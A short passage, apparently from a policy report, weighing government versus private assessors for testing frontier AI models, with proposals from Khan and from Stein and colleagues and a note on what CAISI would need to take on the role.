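Khan thinks Congress should consider government assessors as an alternative to private ones, because a pool of qualified private assessors does not yet exist and, with only about five frontier developers, the government could handle the work. She adds that this could be faster to set up and more independent. Stein and colleagues also favour public testers for the most dangerous abilities, particularly where testing requires deep access to a model. A public body could reserve time for new companies and charge them less. But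 in the United States that body would probably be CAISI, which would first need a permanent director, several times its present staff and permission to publish its findings.
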